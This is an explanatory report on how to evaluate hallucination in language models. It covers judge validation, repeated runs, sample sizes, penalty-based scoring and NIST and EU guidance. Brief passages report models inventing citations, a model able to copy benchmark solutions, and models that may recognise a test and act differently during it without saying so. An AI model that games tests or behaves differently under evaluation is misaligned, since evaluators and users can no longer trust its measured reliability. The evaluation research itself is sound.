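Two postgraduate students checked the judge on ten research answers containing about 120 claims in total. The work took around ten hours because they had to understand the cited papers first. The table shows how often each automatic judge agreed with the labels the students settled on.

| Comparison | Source exists | Source supports claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
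| HalluHard's judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge matched the students' decisions about support most often, but its three-point lead over the OpenAI model is only three or four claims. It was also about a third as expensive, which is a clearer advantage. Another person reviewed 100 of its decisions in law and agreed with 94% of those about existence and 86% of those about support. Fan and colleagues report no such check for medicine or programming.

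Disagreement about 12% of claims matters when a model's rate is only 30%. If every disagreement were a false alarm, Claude Opus 4.5's rate on research questions with search would fall from 29.6% to about 17.5%. But the judge erred in both directions. The students accepted a summary of a psychology book, but the judge rejected it because the book didn't contain the sample questions that the model had added for physics teachers. In a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri", the judge accepted a general rule about puns that the human reviewer couldn't find in the court's opinion.

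The students disagreed with each other over the same issue. One wanted the source to use the claim's specific terms, while the other accepted a source that clearly supported the idea. Using a better judge won't be enough to settle this, because someone has to decide how closely a paraphrase must follow its source.

### Errors that return in later answers

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the input for each new answer. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later. On research questions, the share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166). For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 3.9% (10 of 256).

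These counts show that errors carry over, but exact repeats are too few to explain much of the increase. If each of Claude's ten repeated references affected one claim, they would add only about one percentage point to its rate across the roughly 1,000 claims checked in the second and third answers. An early error could still affect later answers in other ways, for instance if a model builds a new argument on a case that doesn't exist.

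The later questions may also be harder. The instructions for writing legal follow-ups require a specific question about precedents, cases or principles. A model that began with a general rule of evidence may then need details of particular rulings, which are easier to get wrong. In programming, hallucination rates fell in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the tasks becoming narrower. Narrower questions may therefore make hallucination less likely in code but more likely in legal citations.

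A controlled test could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask the same follow-up question twice, once after the model's own first answer and once after a corrected version of it. If the model made fewer errors after the corrected version, the earlier mistakes would explain the difference.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions to find out when models decline to answer. Some were about things that don't exist, such as how tall "Mount Everbriar" is or who wrote a made-up paper. Others were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist or the identifier of a paper with six citations. The questions about artworks and papers followed the same templates whether the item was real or invented.

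Models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented and to hallucinate when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure titles because the training data contains a little information about them, whereas it contains none about invented ones. Kalai and colleagues showed that binary grading rewards such guesses.

Invented names are therefore a poor test of caution on their own. A model could decline every question about a fictional mountain and still make up the details of a real but little-known court case. Users are also more likely to ask about obscure things that exist than about invented ones.

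Models abstained much more often on the short questions than on the long ones. A model that often answers "I don't know" on a test like SimpleQA may therefore still invent details when asked for an explanation with references.

GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with reasoning. These results suggest that the effect of reasoning on abstention depends on the model, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training reduced abstention on average.

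### Hard questions and long answers

HalluHard was designed to make hallucination as hard to avoid as possible, according to a listing by C4DT, the digital trust centre at EPFL, the Swiss university where the benchmark's two lead authors work. Its rates therefore don't measure how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. Few people ask a model without web search for exact citations, and that demand probably explains part of the 84% rate on research questions.

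But the questions aren't all obscure. One asks how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, deals with incomplete observations, which is a textbook topic. The SimpleQA team kept only questions that models had failed, but Fan and colleagues don't describe any such step. Much of the difficulty seems to come from having to write a detailed answer and support each claim, which lawyers and researchers do routinely.

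Longer answers don't automatically raise the rates in law, research and medicine, even though they contain more claims that could be wrong. The judge checks at most five claims per answer and reports the share that fail, so if an answer grows from 10 claims to 20 and the same share lacks support, the expected rate doesn't change. In programming, length does count against a model, because one invented function fails the whole answer.

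In the legal results, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 734 distinct references at its lowest reasoning effort and 1,073 at its highest, while its hallucination rate stayed at about 45%. GPT-5.2 went from 647 references without reasoning to 920 at its highest setting, and its rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer answers create more risk of hallucination, but extra claims raise the rate per claim only if they are less reliable than the others.

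Length still matters to someone reading a whole answer, as it does with summaries. The ten answers the students checked contained about 12 claims each. If 30% of claims lacked support and the errors were independent, a 12-claim answer would contain 3.6 unsupported claims on average, and only 1.4% of such answers would contain none.

Checking a fixed number of claims also doesn't measure how much useful information an answer contains. Fan and colleagues argue that using a fixed number keeps models comparable, but a model that made five cautious, general claims could get a lower hallucination rate than one that gave a full answer.

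### The same question on different days

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers a failure that a single benchmark run can miss. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. These questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive subjects. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer.

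If a chatbot gets a particular question wrong one day in seven, a single test would miss the fault 86% of the time, but asking the question every day for ten weeks would produce about ten wrong answers.

A stable overall score doesn't rule this out. When Fan and colleagues changed the setting for randomness in Claude Opus 4.5's word choice, its average rate moved only from 60.0% to 59.6%. Jackson and colleagues likewise found that AA-Omniscience scores hardly changed over ten runs. But a chatbot that got two of 22 questions wrong every day would keep the same score even if it failed on a different pair each time.

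A chatbot's answer might change because of random variation, because it found different web pages, or because the company updated the model overnight. Asking the public version questions every day can reveal these changes, but it can't show which cause was responsible.

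## What better evaluation requires

Testers could have caught many of the failures described so far with existing methods, such as hiding part of the input, writing new questions or having people check the automatic judge. Few benchmarks combine these methods. Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly all of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed.

Official advice on evaluation is recent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for independent testers. The guide covers much the same steps as this section, which presents them in the order someone would follow to build a test.

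### Defining the failure

A tester first has to decide what counts as a failure and what to divide the number of failures by. For a hallucination test, that means choosing whether to measure factuality or faithfulness, deciding how to mark a hedged answer, and stating whether the rate is a share of all questions, attempted answers or claims.

The International Network recommends writing down a precise definition and what it leaves out before the test, and measuring the parts of a broad ability separately. HalluHard, for example, separates citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the claim.

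Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers they reviewed defined what was being measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned ideas that researchers still dispute, such as "harmlessness". For disputed ideas, they suggest also stating what doesn't count. For example, a test of reasoning could specify that repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning.

The best measure also depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know what share of all the chatbot's answers will be wrong. A developer who wants to make a model more cautious needs to know how often it attempts questions it can't answer correctly.

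### Choosing questions from real use

Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a plain-English request, and 28.5% used only artificial ones, such as questions about an invented conversation. Artificial tasks can isolate a single ability, but users can't tell from a model's error rate on these tasks how often it will be wrong on their own questions.

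Only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their questions at random from a defined pool. Random sampling lets a tester generalize from the test to the pool, but a plain random sample may contain few of the questions that matter most. Suppose 80% of users' questions are general and 20% are specialist, and a model gets 5% of the general ones and 30% of the specialist ones wrong. Its error share in use is

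0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

A test with equal numbers of each kind would give 17.5%. Extra specialist questions are still worth including because they make the 30% figure more precise. The tester should then publish both rates and weight them by real use to get the overall figure.

Evaluations should test models in the languages that users speak, because a test in English can't measure how often a model invents facts in Swahili. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks and named cultural and linguistic bias as one of three main problems.

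### How many questions a test needs

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

GPQA-Diamond, a widely used benchmark of graduate-level science, has only 198 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25/198), or about 3.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points (1.96 standard errors) either side of the score. Halving that interval would take four times as many questions, and narrowing it to one point either side would take about 9,600.

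Comparing two models can take fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose one model is three percentage points better than another, both score around 50%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If each model gets a separate set of questions, each set needs about 4,400. If both take the same test and exactly one is right on 15% of the questions, the test needs about 1,300. The International Network recommends doing this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before testing.

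NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The interval of seven points either way is for generalized accuracy. If a model always gave the same answers, one run would measure its benchmark accuracy exactly but leave its generalized accuracy just as uncertain. When NIST analysed the results of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those pairs, one model was reliably better on the benchmark's questions but might not be better on new ones.

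Rare failures need a different calculation, because the formula above gives a standard error of zero when a tester sees no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance equal to 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 / *n*

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate is probably below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. With only 100 trials, a tester would have a 37% chance of never seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

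The trials have to be independent. If a tester runs 30 prompts ten times each and every prompt gives the same result each time, the 300 trials carry no more information than 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. The tester also has to recognize failures. If the judge catches only 70% of them, 300 trials with no detected failures give a limit of 1.4%.

### Baselines and private questions

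Before publishing a test, its designers should run it with part of the input missing to check for shortcuts. They should also keep some questions private or replace them regularly, to detect overfitting. Bean and colleagues also recommend adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to the public files so that developers can find test material and remove it from training data. This works only if developers search for the string and people who copy the questions copy the string too.

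Testers can also overfit. They often try several prompts and settings to get a model's best performance. If they choose among them using the same questions that produce the final score, some of the gain will be due to luck. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests looking closely at two to five questions, tuning the prompt on 70–80% of the set, and using the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

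On a small test, that split leaves too few questions for a precise result. On GPQA-Diamond, it would leave 40 to 59 questions for the final score, and at 50% accuracy the confidence interval would extend about 13 to 15 points either way. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with few questions would do better to tune on a different but similar set.

### Scoring at several penalties

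An evaluation should report the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It should also report scores under several penalties for wrong answers, because developers can tune a model to any single penalty.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 70% chance on 20 and a 20% chance on the other 40. Its confidence in each answer matches these chances. Its developer can have it answer every question, only those where its confidence is above 50%, or only those where its confidence is above 90%. The model loses *L* points for each wrong answer.

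| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *L* = 0 | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 | −300 |
| When more than 50% sure | 52 | 8 | 40 | 52 | 44 | −20 |
| When more than 90% sure | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 20 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but each policy scores highest at a different penalty. A leaderboard that used only *L* = 1 would encourage developers to adopt the policy in the middle row, and the resulting model would do more harm than good for a user who needs *L* = 9. With open rubrics at several penalties, a model would need to switch between the policies to score best.

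### Checking the judge against people

Automatic judges make mistakes in both directions. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is *t*, the rate the judge reports is

observed = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

*t* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

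Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of answers. The true failure rate is then (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 4.6%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 46 contain a failure, and the judge catches 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 954 sound answers, so most of its flags are false.

These errors also make models look more alike. With the same judge, a model that fails 2% of the time would have an observed failure rate of 6.3%, and one that fails 6% of the time would have an observed rate of 8.9%. The second model fails three times as often as the first, but its observed rate would be only about 40% higher.

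When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. In the first example, a specificity of 0.93 would give a true rate of 1.6%, and 0.97 would give 7.5%. People would have to label about 460 sound answers just to establish that the specificity lies in that range.

Having people review every answer the judge flags often takes less work. In the example, they would check 80 answers and confirm 32 failures. Dividing 32 by the sensitivity of 0.70 gives the same estimate of 46 failures, without needing the specificity. Because the estimate still depends on the sensitivity, people also have to look for failures among the answers the judge passed.

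Both methods assume that the judge is as accurate on the new answers as it was on the ones people labelled. Vectara's HHEM did worse on summaries by newer models than on those by older models, so the assumption can fail. It can also fail for one model and hold for another. Ni and colleagues warn that a judge such as GPT-4 may favour text that resembles its own.

The International Network recommends checking automated judges against people on a representative sample. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, which combines the two sets of labels. The judge labels all the answers, people label a random sample, and the tester adjusts the judge's overall failure rate by the average difference between the two on that sample. If the judge flags 8% of 10,000 answers as failures, and its failure rate on a sample of 500 is three percentage points higher than the rate people find, the corrected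 rate is 5%.

Whether this improves on the human labels alone depends on how often the judge disagrees with people. With 500 human labels and a true rate of 5%, the interval from the human labels alone is about 1.9 points either way. If the judge disagrees with people on 6% of answers, adding its labels widens the interval to 2.2 points. If it disagrees on only 1%, the interval shrinks to about one point.

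### Repeating the runs

A model can give different answers to the same question even when the tester turns off deliberate randomness, partly because of how companies process many requests together. The average score may hardly change between runs, but repeating the test shows whether the failures are predictable.

Suppose two models each score 70% on 100 tasks. The first always fails the same 30. The second has a 70% chance of solving each task on each attempt. After five runs, a tester could summarize the results in three ways.

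| Tasks solved, out of 100 | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average per run | 70 | 70 |
| In all five runs | 70 | 17 |
| In at least one of five runs | 70 | nearly 100 |

A company could avoid using the first model for tasks it fails, but would have to check all of the second model's work. The second model may be more useful where checking is easy, for example when a program can test five attempts and keep one that works. Reporting only the best of several attempts would hide the second model's unreliability.

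Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement of testing. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, running each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers were proposing to NIST their own way of measuring reliability, and they describe the findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of tests.

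The researchers also found that mistakes in the answer key distort calibration more than accuracy. An agent that solves a task and is confident in its answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures.

Repeating a test is no substitute for adding questions. Suppose a model averages 50% on 198 questions, and four fifths of the variation in its scores comes from differences in question difficulty. Running the test five times would narrow the confidence interval for generalized accuracy from ±7.0 percentage points to ±6.4. Doubling the number of questions and running each once would narrow it to ±4.9.

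### Publishing prompts, tools and settings

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs and compiles benchmarks, studied how much a score depends on the way a tester runs the model. It found that four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond used different prompts and randomness settings. When it tried various prompts and settings with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

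Epoch AI found that the differences in this range were not statistically significant and that scores varied about as much when it kept the set-up the same, although news reports took the range as evidence that settings change the score. At 77% accuracy on 198 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about six points either way. A test this small is imprecise, and any effect of the prompt was too small for it to detect.

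Settings matter much more for agents. Changing the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Sampling error on 500 tasks is only about four points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. A leaderboard that combines results from different scaffolds may be ranking the scaffolds as much as the models.

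The company that hosts an open model also affects its score. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's charts show that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and Epoch AI marked a question as wrong if it still produced an error after three retries. Users of those hosts would have had the same trouble, but the lower scores don't measure what the model knows. Epoch AI doesn't count such errors in its regular benchmark results.

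Omitted tasks can also affect a score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems. If a model passed 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it passed.

A report should name the exact model version, host, prompt, tools, scaffold and scoring program, and list any tasks that the tester left out. The International Network also recommends keeping full records of what the model and the judge wrote. Testers can search these records for copied answers, misunderstood instructions and signs that the model recognized it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it than in ordinary use, and its output may not mention the test.

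### What designers and developers do now

Bean and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how researchers build benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the test measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
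| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some questions at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The percentages are approximate because one expert did most of the reviewing for each paper. When a second expert reviewed 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and it covers how researchers designed the tests, not how developers later ran them.

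Developers seem to report their scores honestly, at least on GPQA, a well-known test. Epoch AI ran it on the best model from each developer that it could test among those released from 2023 to 2025, and most developers' own figures were close to its results. But GPQA records only whether an answer is right, so this agreement can't show whether developers disclose how often their models invent facts or decline to answer.

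Some published figures separate wrong answers from unanswered questions, such as the SimpleQA results in OpenAI's 2025 post on hallucination. A net score like Anthropic's, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is not enough because a model with 20 right answers and no wrong ones gets the same score as a model with 60 right and 40 wrong. Readers need at least two of the three shares (right, wrong and unanswered) to work out the third.

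### Guidance from NIST and the EU

NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026. The voluntary guidance covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, it advises testers to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions, and qualify their claims. It also describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The International Network was still citing the draft in July.

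The draft focuses on capabilities, meaning what a model can do. The International Network's document does too, and it explicitly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Both documents therefore only partly cover hallucination, which depends on what a model knows and how readily it answers when it doesn't know. A tester could follow either document and still publish only an accuracy score.

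NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) may help to fill this gap. The draft, which was open for comments until 6 October, describes a four-stage method that organizations can use to design tests for their own purposes. For example, a law firm could use it to build a test for invented citations, but would have to decide for itself how to score abstentions.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also started testing models itself, on questions that developers haven't seen. The first three tasks all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the first phase will accept very few outside models or tests, as Executive Gov reports. The programme is an early trial of blind testing by a public body and doesn't yet cover invented facts in ordinary text answers.

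According to the International Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test. IQuest-Coder's first SWE-bench score would fail this requirement because the model could copy the solutions. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test.

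These requirements come from the code's chapter on safety and security, so they don't necessarily apply to the general-knowledge scores that a company advertises. They are also broad enough that a developer could argue an accuracy score meets all three, although a test that ignores false answers would have weak external validity because it would be a poor guide to real use.

### What the remedies cost

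Keeping questions private protects them from leaks but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Auditors could identify the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public. Outsiders also may not know who paid for a private test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems. Designers can reduce these risks by disclosing their funding, letting independent experts inspect the questions, and publishing the questions they retire.

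Testing a model on private questions can also expose the questions to the company that hosts the model. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service is the best reference for how a model should perform but often has weaker data security than an outside host. A tester may therefore have to choose between a host that protects the questions and one that runs the model properly.

Expert checking is slow. The two students who checked HalluHard's judge needed about five minutes per claim. At that rate, reviewing the 80 flagged answers in the earlier example would take each person nearly seven hours, and labelling 460 sound answers would take about 38. Automation saves this time, but the International Network warns that it can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily instead of what they intended to measure.

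Harder tests also cost more to write. Epoch AI argues that the old method of making benchmarks is obsolete. Designers used to write short, easily graded text questions on which human experts outperformed models. GPQA was made this way and is now saturated. Designers can add images, use longer tasks or ask questions that are harder to grade, but each of these takes more time and money.

New questions also make it harder to compare results over time. Suppose last year's best model scored 60% on the old version of a test and this year's best scores 66% on the new one. If last year's model scores only 54% on the new version, the real gain is 12 points, not six. Testers can calculate this only if they can still run the old model, but companies withdraw models from service. Keeping some questions in both versions also helps, but those questions have more time to leak.

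The International Network does not say which steps testers with little money should prioritize. Several cost almost nothing. Testers already have the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and know which prompt and settings they used, so they can publish these without further experiments. A confidence interval takes one line of arithmetic, and a baseline with part of the input missing takes one more run. Human checks on a judge take longer, but a published hallucination rate is hard to interpret without them. Writing new questions every year is probably the most expensive step, and it matters most for popular public tests, because developers have the strongest reason to optimize for them.
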